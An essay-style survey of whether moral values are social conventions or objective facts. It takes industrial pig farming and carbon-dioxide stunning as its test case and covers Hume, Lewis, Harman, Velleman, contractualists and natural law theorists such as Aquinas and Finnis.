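# Moral values as social norms or as objective facts

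## The question, and why animal farming is a good example

Moral values are views about which kinds of conduct are right, wrong, permitted or required. People disagree about what these views are based on. Some think that societies produce moral values much as they produce manners and laws, and that the values have no basis beyond the people who uphold them. Others think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, so a whole society can be mistaken about them. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies this dispute. It covers what moral claims mean, what could make them true and how anyone could know them, while other branches study which acts are right.

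The dispute is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised June 2026), Herodotus and Protagoras seem to have held that moral truth varies with the group, but the idea became prominent only in the twentieth century, mainly through anthropology. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Many philosophers reject that claim, but a few well-known ones defend versions of it.

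### Four questions

Arguments about the status of morality often run four questions together:

- What caused people to have the moral preferences they have? (A moral preference is a settled attitude for or against a kind of conduct, including conduct by others, that a person feels to be more than taste.)
- What, if anything, makes a moral claim true?
- What do people take themselves to be claiming when they call something wrong?
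- Should people tolerate those whose moral views differ from their own?

The question about causes and the question about truth are the easiest to confuse, partly because people can ask both in the same words. When biologists ask where morality comes from, they usually want a causal history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out that a philosopher who asks this more likely wants to know what justifies moral principles or what makes obligations binding.

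Arithmetic shows why the causal history does not settle the matter. Most people believe that seven and five make twelve because a teacher told them so, and numerals and methods of calculation have spread through trade, conquest and schooling. We cannot infer from this whether seven and five would make twelve in a world without schools. Some philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and, more recently, Jared Warren, hold that arithmetic is true by convention (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). But they argue from a theory of how definitions and rules of inference fix what is true, not from the fact that children learn sums from adults. Similarly, if people who grew up on pig farms came to approve of pig farming, their upbringing would explain their approval without showing it to be either correct or mistaken.

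However, a belief's causes can be relevant to whether it is true. If they would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, that seems to be a reason to doubt it. Philosophers call this kind of argument a debunking argument. It needs a premise about how reliable those causes are, as well as an account of the belief's history. It may also prove more than its users want. Clarke-Doane contends in *Debunking Arguments* that if such arguments undermine belief in morality, they also undermine belief in mathematics.

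What people think they are claiming is another separate question. Astrologers meant to report facts about the influence of the planets, but there were no such facts. Ordinary speakers might likewise mean to state objective moral truths and be wrong that any exist.

### Stance-independence, conventions and norms

A claim is stance-independent if its truth doesn't depend on what any person or group believes, wants or has agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1,000. Everyone could be wrong about the carbon, but if everyone thought the diamond was worth more, it would be worth more. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, counts hypothetical attitudes as stances too. On that definition, if an act is wrong because fully informed people would object to it, its wrongness depends on a stance, even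 if no fully informed person has ever lived.

Moral truths can be stance-independent and still depend on facts about minds. Pain is a state of mind, and hardly anyone denies that the pain an act causes can affect whether the act is wrong. A person who believes in stance-independent moral truth can accept this, because the pain is part of the situation being judged. On this view, it counts against the act whether or not any observer cares about it.

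A convention is a regularity that people follow because others do, though a different one would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention* gives a philosophical account that *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably still the received view. Lewis treated conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which people want to match one another and have several ways to do so. Some groups greet by shaking hands, others by bowing, and either works if everyone does the same. People can follow a convention without having made an agreement. David Hume, whose eighteenth-century analysis Lewis built on, gave the example of two men in a boat who row in time with each other without having promised to.

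A social norm is a shared rule that people expect each other to follow, and they disapprove of or punish those who break it. Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* distinguishes social norms from conventions by the interests at stake. People who follow a convention give up little, since they mostly want to do as others do. Following a social norm often means acting against one's narrow self-interest, for example by sharing or keeping a burdensome promise, in situations where interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. On Bicchieri's account, people comply if they expect enough others to comply and believe that others think they ought to. The penalties are informal and range from gossip to ostracism, though some norms are not enforced at all.

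Bicchieri also separates social norms from moral rules, which a person may follow regardless of what others do. This suggests a rough test for any particular preference. If someone who refuses to eat pork would still refuse even if all their friends ate it, their refusal does not depend on a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. The test covers only present motives. They may have learned the attitude from parents or a religious community, and it may still be mistaken.

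We can call a practice a social norm without recommending it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) notes that many norms are inefficient, harmful or widely unpopular. A fact can also depend on convention and still be real. Property rights plausibly rest on convention, but it is still true that a particular person owns a particular house. Someone who says that morality is conventional can therefore say that moral claims are true.

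### Three senses of relativism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of moral relativism. Descriptive relativism holds that societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and that these disagreements matter more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that the truth or justification of a moral judgement is relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of a group. Normative relativism holds that people should not interfere with conduct based on moral views they reject, at least where reasoning cannot resolve the disagreement.

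The claim about societies does not imply the claim about truth without extra premises, and the claim about truth does not imply tolerance without them either. Societies may have different rules because their circumstances differ. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, observes that drivers ought to keep left in England and right in France, though both may be following the same principle of obeying local law and custom. An Arctic community without crops and a city full of supermarkets could likewise reach different rules about meat from one shared principle. Defenders of relativism reply that differing circumstances do not explain every moral disagreement, and Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, lists the rightness of eating animals among their examples.

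The step to tolerance fails for a different reason. If moral truth varies from society to society, then so does the truth of "people ought to be tolerant", which may be false in some societies. Someone who believes in universal moral truths can defend tolerance as one of them. There is some evidence that people who accept relativism tend to be more tolerant, but this psychological finding does not show that relativism gives anyone a reason to be tolerant.

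Writers use these terms differently. Harman uses "normative moral relativism" for the view that different moral demands can apply to two people without a deeper shared demand that explains the difference. This view is not about tolerance. Strictly speaking, relativism is also compatible with objective moral facts. *Moral Anti-Realism* describes a hypothetical person who thinks that different castes have different duties and that this is simply a fact about the universe. Most relativists instead attribute such differences to human practices.

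### What industrial animal farming involves

Industrial animal farming means raising animals for food in close confinement and at large scale. Familiar forms of confinement include cages for laying hens and crates for breeding sows. The system also includes slaughter. Since 2003, official bodies in Britain and the European Union have repeatedly reviewed one slaughter method, the stunning of pigs with carbon dioxide.

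The Animal Welfare Committee's *Opinion on the welfare impacts on pigs of high concentration CO2 gas* (2025) describes the procedure. The committee is an independent expert body that advises the British governments. A moving gate usually pushes a group of five to seven pigs into a metal cage, and machinery lowers the cage into a pit of gas. The gas dissolves in the moist lining of the eyes, nose, mouth and lungs and forms carbonic acid, which activates pain receptors. This begins at concentrations of around 40 to 50 percent, and abattoirs use far more. The gas also produces "air hunger", the urge to breathe that builds up when a person holds their breath. Humans report intense air hunger at concentrations as low as 7 percent. Breathing harder gives no relief because it draws in more gas. The pigs cry out, gasp and try to escape before they lose consciousness, which takes 21 to 60 seconds.

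This is the usual method in Britain. Defra's *Results of the 2024 FSA Slaughter Sector Survey in England and Wales* (2024), a government survey of every operating slaughterhouse during one week of February 2024, reports that it was used on 90 percent of pigs, up from 88 percent in 2022. British slaughterhouses killed about 10.3 million fattening pigs in 2024.

By number, though, animal farming is mostly chicken farming. In the survey week, slaughterhouses in England and Wales killed 18.4 million meat chickens, 94 percent of all the animals they killed. They stunned about 77 percent of these chickens with gas. Producers have also changed the animals through breeding and feeding. Pigs now reach market weight sooner than they did two decades ago and are slaughtered younger, yet the average carcass weighs about 10 kilograms more.

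The Animal Welfare Committee sets out a case for stunning pigs with carbon dioxide. The gas lets pigs stay in groups, which reduces stress from handling, and it allows faster processing and better meat. Automated electrical stunning works almost instantly, but staff must first move the pigs into single file, often with paddles or electric prods. Several academics told the committee that it is difficult to compare the stress of separation with the pain of the gas. Argon causes less distress but takes longer to kill. The committee's predecessor nonetheless called high-concentration carbon dioxide unacceptable in 2003 and recommended phasing it out within five years. Its share of pig slaughter has since grown. *Welfare advisory group recommend the phasing out of CO2* (Driver, 2025), written for the National Pig Association, reports that in October 2025 the present committee again recommended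 a phase-out within five years.

### Two disputants

Suppose two people have read all of this and accept it. The critic says that industrial animal farming is a grave wrong. The philosopher Ayars (2026) takes this view in *The Worth of Moral Worth*, calling factory farming an atrocity and likening learning about carbon dioxide stunning to learning of gas chambers for millions of humans. Ayars cites an estimate that American slaughterhouses kill roughly 117 million pigs a year this way, and calculates that twenty seconds of conscious suffering for each would add up to more than seventy years. The defender says that farming animals is normal and acceptable, because people have long eaten meat, the law permits and regulates the practice, and the industry has to choose between imperfect methods.

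Calling a practice "normal and acceptable" makes two claims. The first is that people commonly do it and approve of it, which a survey could confirm. The second is that it is morally acceptable. The main positions differ on what makes moral claims true, and therefore on how different these two claims are.

| Position | What it holds | What would settle the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Conventionalism | A group's norms or agreements make moral claims true | The norms or agreements of the group |
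| Relativism | Moral claims are true or false only relative to some group's or person's standards | The relevant standards; if these differ, both parties may be right |
| Law-based views | Morality is a law, whether of nature, God, reason or the state | What that law requires |
| Moral realism | Some moral claims are true stance-independently | The moral facts, whatever either party's society thinks |
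| Constructivism | Moral truths are whatever a specified procedure or standpoint of practical reasoning yields | What the procedure yields about animals |
| Expressivism | Moral statements express attitudes or plans and do not report facts | No moral fact; the two differ in attitude |
| Error theory | Moral claims aim to state objective truths, and none are true | No moral fact, though both assume there is one |

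The positions overlap. Many conventionalists are relativists, and someone who believes in a natural moral law may well be a realist. The use of "realist" also varies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* requires only that a realist believe that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of those claims are true. It treats independence from human thought as a further condition that some accounts add. The dispute about social norms is about whether moral facts have that independence.

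The positions are hard to tell apart by their verdicts on many familiar wrongs. Theft breaks a social norm, breaks the law, violates what most people would agree to and, if there are objective moral truths, very probably violates one of them too. Its victims can also complain, retaliate or refuse to cooperate in future, which gives everyone else a reason to maintain a rule against it. Pigs are affected by farming as directly as anyone could be, but they cannot make an agreement, bargain over its terms or punish a breach. Any norm that protects them, such as the British law against slaughtering pigs without stunning, exists because people want it to. The positions differ when people do not want such a norm. A conventionalist then has difficulty saying that the pigs are wronged, while a realist can easily say so but has to explain what makes it true and how anyone could know.

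Infants cannot bargain or punish either, but they make a poorer example because almost nobody disputes that it is wrong to hurt them, whereas many people criticize animal farming and many defend it. Animal farming is still an imperfect test because some of the disagreement is about facts, namely how much animals feel and whether the alternatives would be better for them. The official reviews agree that carbon dioxide stunning causes pigs pain and distress, so using it as the example reduces this problem but does not remove it.

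Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions in this dispute. Only philosophical argument directly addresses what makes moral claims true. Formal models and group experiments can show how a norm might arise and persist among people who never planned it. Experiments on moral judgement test whether people treat a moral wrong differently from a broken convention, which helps establish what people think they are claiming when they call something wrong. Surveys ask people this directly. Surveys of philosophers also record informed opinion about what makes moral claims true, which is some evidence, though weaker than an argument. The historical and anthropological record shows how much moral views vary and what changes them. It can support or undermine descriptive relativism, but it bears on what makes moral claims true only when combined with an argument about what best explains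 the variation. Whether the critic should tolerate the defender's farm is itself a moral question. Evidence about the likely effects of interfering is relevant, but no survey or experiment could answer the question alone.

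## Morality as convention or agreement

Conventionalists hold that a society's norms or agreements make moral claims true. If so, people can create new obligations. Defenders usually start with conventions that have little to do with morality. They explain how a convention could become a norm that people enforce, and then argue that moral demands are norms of that kind. Farmed animals take no part in making these norms, so what the view implies for them depends on the people who do.

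### From rowing to property

Hume's two rowers keep time without having promised to. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman explains this by comparing the boat with a tandem bicycle. Either rider on a tandem can ease off and leave most of the pedalling to the other, but when two rowers have one oar each, easing off only sends the boat in circles. Both rowers want a level of effort that will get them across without wearing them out, and if one such level is obvious, they will settle on it without discussing it.

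Hume thought that property began in a similar way. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that each person gains by leaving other people's goods alone, provided they do the same. People notice this and gradually come to rely on one another's restraint. Before such a practice exists, people possess things but do not own them, so nobody can steal. At first people respect property out of self-interest. Later they also disapprove of thefts that do not harm them, because they sympathize with the victims.

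Fricker points out in *Styles of Moral Relativism* that Hume regarded only a few virtues as socially constructed in this way and many more as natural to human beings. This matters for animals. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among us but were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. He added that humans plainly stand in this relation to animals. Hume could therefore call the gassing of pigs cruel without finding any convention against it, but someone who thinks that all of morality is conventional could not.

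### What turns a convention into a norm

Lewis's definition of convention concerns a population and a situation that keeps recurring in it, such as two cars meeting on a road. A regularity in how people behave in that situation is a convention if, in almost every instance:

- almost everyone conforms to it;
- almost everyone expects almost everyone else to conform;
- almost everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
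- almost everyone prefers that any one more person conform, provided that almost everyone else does;
- almost everyone would prefer that any one more person follow some incompatible alternative, if almost everyone else followed that instead.

All of this must also be common knowledge, which means roughly that people know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

Driving on the right meets every condition. Respect for property may not, because a thief can want everyone else to respect property and still prefer to steal. The condition about alternatives fits much of morality even less well, since people who condemn torture do not usually think it would be fine if everyone did it. Wanting to do what other people do is not enough to sustain rules like these, so they also need the expectations and penalties that Bicchieri describes.

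Maria Baghramian and Annalisa Coliva object that people could not create morality in this way, because they would already need moral ideas to discuss which rules to adopt. Boghossian, in *Establishing Moral Norms by Convention*, replies that people need not discuss anything. They can punish those who do a certain thing, teach children not to do it, and encourage anger at anyone who does. The conventions of language must have begun without words too. Boghossian is a critic of relativism, but he thinks this objection fails. He adds that even if people needed some inborn moral beliefs to get started, being inborn would not make those beliefs objectively true.

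### Morality as a bargain

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975), Harman argues that moral obligations come from an implicit agreement, in which each member of a group intends to follow certain rules on the understanding that the others intend to do so too. On his account, members press for rules that suit them, put up with some that they cannot change, and settle into a compromise that reflects how much power each of them has.

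Harman's evidence includes the common judgment that a surgeon must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with the organs, even though surgeons have a general duty to help their patients. *Harman's Moral Relativism* (Lomasky, 1979) sets out his explanation of why the duty not to harm is so much stronger. Everyone, rich or poor, gains from a strong rule against harming people. An equally strong rule of mutual aid would disadvantage the rich and strong, who would give most of the help and seldom need any. Our rule about aid is weaker because only a weaker rule could win general acceptance.

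Lomasky doubts that bargaining would lead to this result. If the rich bargain selfishly, it is unclear why they would accept any duty to help. The philosopher Christopher New pointed out that someone strong but poor might also lose from a rule against harm, because it would stop that person from robbing someone weak and rich. Harman replied that the rich can afford armies. Lomasky (1980), in *Relativism and Rights*, answers that the poor outnumber the rich, so nobody can say in general how the bargain would turn out. The surgeon example is also a problem, because rich and poor are about equally prone to degenerative disease, so selfish bargainers might be quite willing to redistribute organs.

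Natural rights could also explain the difference between harm and help. If each person has a natural right to lead their own life, harming people interferes with that right, while a strong duty of aid would put everyone permanently on call for everyone else's projects. Lomasky admits to not having shown that such rights exist. But if they would explain the difference about as well as a bargain does, the difference is only weak evidence for a bargain.

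Infants are a harder case for Harman because, as Lomasky notes, they are in a very poor position to bargain, yet we regard infanticide as a serious harm. Harman could say that adults care about infants and press for rules on their behalf. By the same reasoning, pigs would get whatever protection people cared enough to fight for, and dogs would get more because more people are fond of them. A pig's pain would matter only through its effect on people. This seems a fairly good description of how animal protection laws come about, but a critic of industrial farming can accept it and still deny that it tells us how people ought to treat pigs.

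### Whom we can say "ought" of

Harman's theory also limits whom we can judge. Harman holds that a moral demand applies to a person only if that person accepts it, or fails to accept it because of factual ignorance, poor reasoning or some non-moral mental defect. He argues that a moral demand always gives the person it applies to a compelling reason to obey, and that a reason must be able to move someone who reasons well and knows the facts. A law, by contrast, applies to everyone in its territory, whether or not they have a compelling reason to obey it.

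Harman's best-known example is a contract killer who works for Murder, Incorporated and whose job is to kill a bank manager called Ortcutt. We can call the killer a loathsome criminal and urge the police to find him. But moral argument would only amuse him, so Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer ought not to kill Ortcutt.

Harman applies the same reasoning to animals. He finds it plausible that a typical middle-class American is subject to a moral demand not to inflict needless suffering on animals. Based on Richard Brandt's *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he thinks that a typical Hopi did not accept so strong a demand, and that this was not due to ignorance or confusion. On his theory, the demand would then bind the American but not the Hopi, even if the animals suffered equally.

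Lomasky argues that Harman has mistaken a pointless remark for a meaningless one. It makes no sense to tell a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian. But if someone told the killer, "You have a job to do, so you ought to get on with it", he would understand and probably agree. If that makes sense, so does telling him that he ought not to do it. We could also say this to a third person who was wondering whether the killer should keep his promise to his employers. Saying it to the killer himself is pointless, but it may still be true.

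Harman held that we can say the Holocaust ought not to have happened, which expresses regret about a state of affairs, but not that Hitler ought not to have ordered it. Fricker finds this absurd, and suggests that such judgements should depend instead on whether the relevant moral ideas were available in the person's culture. Hitler had certainly come across the idea that mass murder is wrong. With this change, we could also blame a British pig farmer who feels no sympathy for pigs, since the farmer has grown up among people who condemn cruelty. Only people who had no real chance of forming the relevant moral idea would be exempt.

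### Agreements that nobody made

A bargain among unequal people favours whoever has more power. Many philosophers have therefore asked what people would agree to under fairer or more rational conditions. Every norm a society has could be wrong by the standard of this hypothetical agreement, so the theory belongs with constructivism more than with conventionalism.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) comes closest to treating morality as a bargain. Gauthier imagined rational, self-interested people dividing the gains from cooperation, and ruled out starting positions that some had reached by taking advantage of others. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) doesn't involve bargaining. On Scanlon's view, an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is looking for principles that others with the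 same aim could accept. A slave has an obvious objection to a principle that permits slavery, whatever the slave's society thinks.

Pigs cannot state an objection, and Gauthier and Scanlon dealt with this differently. Gauthier placed animals outside a morality of mutual advantage. Humans can take what they want from pigs without the pigs' cooperation, so humans gain nothing by making an agreement with them. Scanlon considered letting a trustee object on an animal's behalf. He also thought we could have strong reasons not to hurt animals even if they fell outside the part of morality his theory describes.

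Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue* (1992), argued that contractualism gives animals no moral standing of their own, because it treats morality as rules that rational agents construct to govern their dealings with one another. Appointing someone to represent pigs would assume that pigs matter, which is the point in dispute. Carruthers gave infants standing for two other reasons. There is no sharp line between an infant and an adult, so a rule that excluded infants might come to exclude some adults, and people could not live with a rule that left their own children unprotected. Cruelty to animals is still a fault on this view, because it shows a cruel character that is likely to affect how a person treats other people.

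Mark Rowlands replied in *Animal Rights* (1998) that nobody earns the ability to reason, just as nobody earns being born rich. If a fair agreement requires contractors to choose rules without knowing how wealthy they will be, they should not know whether they will be rational either. Contractors who did not know whether they would be humans or pigs would be very unlikely to agree to industrial farming.

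Rowlands and Carruthers both appeal to a fair agreement but reach opposite conclusions about pigs, because they disagree about whose interests the agreement should take into account. The idea of agreement does not seem able to settle that by itself. Lomasky similarly replies to Harman that if every rational person has reason to accept a moral claim, those reasons justify it and the bargaining is redundant. Contractualists can answer that we use the agreement to identify which reasons count, namely people's objections to the burdens a principle would place on them. This is a substantial answer for disputes among people, but it is less helpful when the dispute is about who may object.

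### Norms that shape the people who follow them

Theories that treat morality as a bargain start from people who already want things. Some recent theories start from society instead, to explain where people's wants and reasons come from.

Velleman compares "wrong" with "tall". A person is tall only relative to some group, and on his view something is wrong only for the members of some community. One objection is that a report of a community's customs gives nobody a reason to follow them, since an anthropologist can describe a taboo without feeling bound by it. Velleman answers by comparing moral claims to directions to Washington Square in New York. "Straight ahead" guides a walker who is facing the right way, but no set of directions could guide everyone wherever they stood. Similarly, when members of a community call something wrong, they mean "wrong for us", and this guides them because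 they belong to that community.

He suggests that these reasons get their force from the need to live with other people. To deal with each other at normal speed, people have to guess what the other person feels and wants. This works only if most people find roughly the same things funny, insulting or serious. A community's shared ways of feeling and acting let its members understand one another, and considerations count as reasons in light of those shared ways.

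Communities cannot converge on just any norms, because all human beings dislike pain and separation, and people who coordinate tend to settle on arrangements that benefit them. Velleman therefore expects every way of life to be recognizable as a kind of morality, though sometimes an appalling one. But nothing in this process favours pigs. The members of a community could understand one another perfectly and still run gas stunning systems at full capacity. The pigs' only protection would be human discomfort at the sight of pain, which would be limited because few people see inside an abattoir.

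*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) goes further in putting society first. It models people on large language models, as minds that absorb a culture and then act by completing its patterns. In effect, a person asks what someone like them does in a situation like this. The paper defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, whereas Lewis's definition relies on preferences. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. Conduct is normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it across a large group of people who are mostly strangers.

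On this theory, personal values come largely from norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), the paper that began this line of work, gives the example of someone who is often encouraged to eat vegetarian food, or who sees everyone around them eating it. They may come to think "I am a vegetarian", and eventually the preference needs no thought, so news that meat is on sale makes no difference to them. They might keep eating this way even among friends who all ate pork, although a norm had caused the preference. The paper also quotes J. L. Mackie's similar remark that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round.

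The theory is mainly about causes. Leibo and colleagues argue that it explains familiar features of norms with fewer assumptions than theories of rational choice. They offer some of its implications as conjectures, for example that newcomers will adopt a population's existing norms. They also deny that "appropriate" means "morally good", and mention that people once considered slavery appropriate. They take no position on whether there are universal moral truths. Anyone using their work to defend conventionalism has to add that only norms could make a moral claim true.

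### The critic and the defender under these theories

Suppose the critic and the defender live in the same society and both accept that nobody should make animals suffer needlessly. Harman can then treat their dispute as real, because both are talking about the demands they share, and at least one of them is wrong about what those demands imply for pig farming. They might settle it by finding out whether a less painful way of stunning pigs would work. A cruder conventionalist, who looked only for a norm about pig farming, would say the defender is right if most people approve of the practice.

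Harman thinks that a critic and a defender of farming are talking past each other if they come from societies with different basic demands. Once they realize this, they should stop saying without qualification that farming is or is not wrong. Velleman agrees that they don't dispute the truth of any claim, but points out that they still disagree about what to do. The critic can go on campaigning against the defender's farm, but she cannot say that the defender has made a moral mistake. The verdict is the same under Scanlon's and Carruthers's theories whether or not the two share a society, because these theories rely on an agreement that neither society has made.

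### The reformer

The most familiar objection to conventionalism concerns people who condemn their own society's norms. If those norms determine what is wrong, then someone who opposed slavery where almost everyone accepted it was mistaken, and their view became correct only once enough people agreed. Most of us would say instead that the reformer was right from the beginning and that others were slow to see it.

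Conventionalists usually reply that reformers appeal to principles already in the agreement. Velleman discusses female circumcision among the Kikuyu of Kenya. If the practice conflicts with other Kikuyu customs, the Kikuyu themselves have reason to give it up, and outsiders can point this out. In Britain, the critic of farming can similarly argue that her neighbours' treatment of pigs does not live up to what they already believe about cruelty. She can point out, for example, that the law requires stunning before slaughter and that the government's own advisers have called high-concentration carbon dioxide unacceptable.

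This reply covers many real reformers, who tend to argue from what their audience accepts. But it works only if a suitable principle is available. Much of the argument about animals depends on the word "needless", and the community decides what counts as a need. If its members sincerely regard cheap pork as one, the critic may have nothing left to appeal to. Velleman accepts this consequence and recommends humility, since a conversation between communities may end without common ground. He allows that some ways of life are more advanced than others, but only in how well they help people understand one another, so stopping the gassing of pigs would not in itself make a society more advanced.

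Another reply is that reformers are trying to change the agreement, not describe it. Leibo and colleagues think moral language works as a kind of sanction. To call something immoral is to claim that the community disapproves of it, that the matter is important and that the rule applies widely, and this puts pressure on listeners. One person's disapproval sets only a weak precedent, so reform usually takes collective action. This may be a good account of how reformers succeed, but it implies that a lone reformer's claim about the community's disapproval is false when she makes it. Most reformers also think they are pointing out a wrong that already exists.

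A conventionalist can say that people who assume one moral standard for everyone misunderstand their own words. Harman comes close to this. He allows that many people use moral terms as if there were such a standard, and he recommends changing the usage, much as Einstein changed the meaning of "simultaneous" after showing that the older usage rested on a false assumption. Harman's position is consistent, but he is proposing to revise ordinary moral thought, so he needs an independent argument that there is no universal standard, which the theory of conventions does not supply.

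### Which group, and who speaks for it

People belong to many groups at once. Velleman treats each person as having exactly one community, which he admits is a simplification. Harman allows that a person can accept two conflicting moralities, as Antigone did when she owed her brother a burial that the king had forbidden. Opposite judgements about what such a person ought to do can then both be true. A farmer's daughter who joins an animal rights group would be in this position when she was with her family.

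This makes the reformer's position look arbitrary. Almost every reformer is right by some group's standards if a group of friends is large enough to have a morality, but wrong at first if only a whole nation counts. Nick Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a set of working notes, sketches a way to order groups in layers, with the norms of smaller groups inside those of larger ones. Bostrom speculates that the outermost layer might consist of norms among powerful civilizations or other agents far beyond Earth. A reformer could then appeal from her own society's norms to those of a larger group. This would help pigs only if the larger group's norms protected them better. Nearly every country permits pig farming, and nobody knows what norms exist beyond Earth, if any.

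Power raises a different problem, because people who live with a practice may simply be unable to stop it. Fricker discusses the story that medieval samurai tested new swords by cutting down a random passer-by. As the philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams have argued, saying that this was acceptable in their culture assumes that the passers-by approved, which is hard to believe. Fricker compares the case to the Sicilian mafia, whose victims nobody would describe as sharing in a "mafia moral culture".

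A conventionalist can accept this and count only norms that the members of a society really endorse. That deals with the samurai case, because the passers-by were members whose endorsement also counted. This requirement is the conventionalist's best protection against rule by the powerful, but it covers only those who can endorse norms. Pigs struggle and cry out in the gas, but they have no view about which norms their society should have, so a poll of everyone able to endorse a norm would leave them out.

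Lomasky raises a related objection to Harman's bargain. Most of us think it much worse to harm people than to leave them without help. If we learned that we think so only because the rich would never accept a stronger duty of aid, most of us would become less confident that the difference matters. If morality really were a bargain, it would be odd for this discovery to weaken morality's authority. Harman objected that this response assumes that relativism is false, since a committed relativist would not mind learning that a duty began as a compromise. Lomasky answers that Harman was supposed to be explaining our moral intuitions, so he cannot set this one aside just because it does not suit his theory.

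Lomasky seems to have the stronger argument, but it is good evidence only that people do not think of their moral views as the terms of a deal, and they could be wrong about that. Learning that a convention is arbitrary also doesn't always weaken it. Drivers who learn that keeping right is arbitrary still keep right, but they never thought the right-hand side was better. Someone who thinks that pigs matter less than dogs usually does think that something about pigs explains why. If they learned that the only explanation was that fewer people had ever spoken up for pigs, they would have some reason to reconsider.

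### When a social norm binds

In *Morality and Socially Constructed Norms* (2023), Laura Valentini defends the view that norms create real obligations but not all of morality. On her view, a social norm exists where enough people are publicly committed to some rule as a general standard of conduct. She argues that we ought to respect other people's commitments because they are an exercise of their agency. We therefore have an obligation to follow a norm if people's commitment to it is authentic, the norm does not require anything morally impermissible, and compliance is not too burdensome. Other considerations can outweigh this obligation.

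This explains why it can be wrong to jump a queue or talk through a funeral, even though other societies manage such things differently. It also gives reformers a basis for criticism, because a norm that supports slavery is impermissible however many people are committed to it. But it means that morality cannot be conventional throughout, because neither the duty to respect people's agency nor the standard that separates permissible norms from impermissible ones can itself come from a social norm.

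Suppose the defender serves the critic pork at dinner, in a place where guests are expected to eat what their host has cooked. On Valentini's view, the custom gives the critic a moral reason to eat it, provided that eating it is otherwise permissible. But the two disagree about whether it is permissible, and the custom cannot resolve that disagreement.

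## Morality as law: nature, God, reason and the state

If a custom can bind people only when what it requires is permissible, something other than custom must determine what is permissible. Many people have thought that a law does this, but they had different laws in mind. Some meant principles that follow from human nature, while others meant God's commands, the requirements of reason, or the rules of a state.

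Calling morality a law leaves open whether it depends on anyone's will. Statutes do, because somebody made them and could have made them differently, and so do God's commands if God was free to give other ones. But nobody could repeal a law of reason, and natural law, as most of its defenders understand it, does not depend on anyone's will either. They think that certain things are good for human beings because of human nature, and that nobody could decide otherwise while that nature stayed the same.

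### Natural law

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas is the central figure in this tradition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics* (2002), Aquinas defined law as a rule of action that comes from whoever has care of a community. He reasoned that God has care of the universe, so the principles God meant rational creatures to live by are law. People can discover these principles without hearing a command, by thinking about what is good for human beings.

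Aquinas writes in the *Summa Theologiae* that the first precept of natural law is to do and pursue good and avoid evil. He compares it with the principle that nobody can affirm and deny the same thing at once. Both are too basic to prove, and little follows from either alone. To learn which things are good, he looks at what human beings are naturally inclined towards. Like everything else that exists, they tend to preserve themselves. Like other animals, they mate and raise their young. As rational beings, they want to know the truth about God and to live in society.

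More specific rules require further reasoning. From the principle that people should act according to reason, Aquinas infers that they should return goods others have left with them. This is right in most cases, but not if the owner wants the goods back to attack the country. He thinks that more detailed rules generally have more exceptions, though a few, such as the rule against killing the innocent, have none.

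John Finnis gave the best-known modern version of natural law theory in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, aesthetic appreciation, play, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. He argues that it is always wrong to intentionally destroy an instance of one of them. Someone who does so for no further purpose treats the good as worthless, and someone who does so to obtain another good assumes that the other is worth more. Finnis thinks both are mistaken, because every basic good has worth and no instance of one is worth more than, less than or exactly as much as another. On this view, murder is wrong because it attacks life, and lying is wrong because it attacks knowledge.

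This argument would forbid slaughtering animals if their lives were instances of a basic good. Finnis and his collaborator Germain Grisez deny that they are. Chartier (2010), in *Natural Law and Animal Rights*, quotes Grisez's view that lower animals "simply cannot be fulfilled by sharing in those goods". Finnis holds that only beings with at least an undeveloped capacity for understanding and free choice, which infants have and pigs lack, can have goods in the full sense. Chartier replies that animals can share in some of the goods on Finnis's own list.

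The choice of basic goods matters too, because if freedom from pain were one of them, a pig could share in it as easily as a person. Most natural law theorists leave out both pleasure and freedom from pain. Some say that freedom from pain does not fulfil human nature, and others that people avoid pain for the sake of some other good, such as inner peace.

### Cruelty that wrongs only people

In the article *Whether it is unlawful to kill any living thing*, Aquinas argues that less perfect things exist for the sake of more perfect ones, so plants exist for animals and animals exist for people. He concludes that killing animals for food is lawful, since people cannot eat them without killing them. He does consider it a sin to kill another man's ox, but only as a kind of theft from the owner.

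The Bible nonetheless forbids some cruelty to animals, such as killing a mother bird together with her young. In the *Summa contra Gentiles* (translated into English as *Of God and His Creatures*), Aquinas suggests that this is because people who get used to treating animals cruelly may go on to treat other people the same way, or because harming an animal may cost someone money. On either explanation, we owe the duty to people even though it concerns animals, and philosophers call this an indirect duty.

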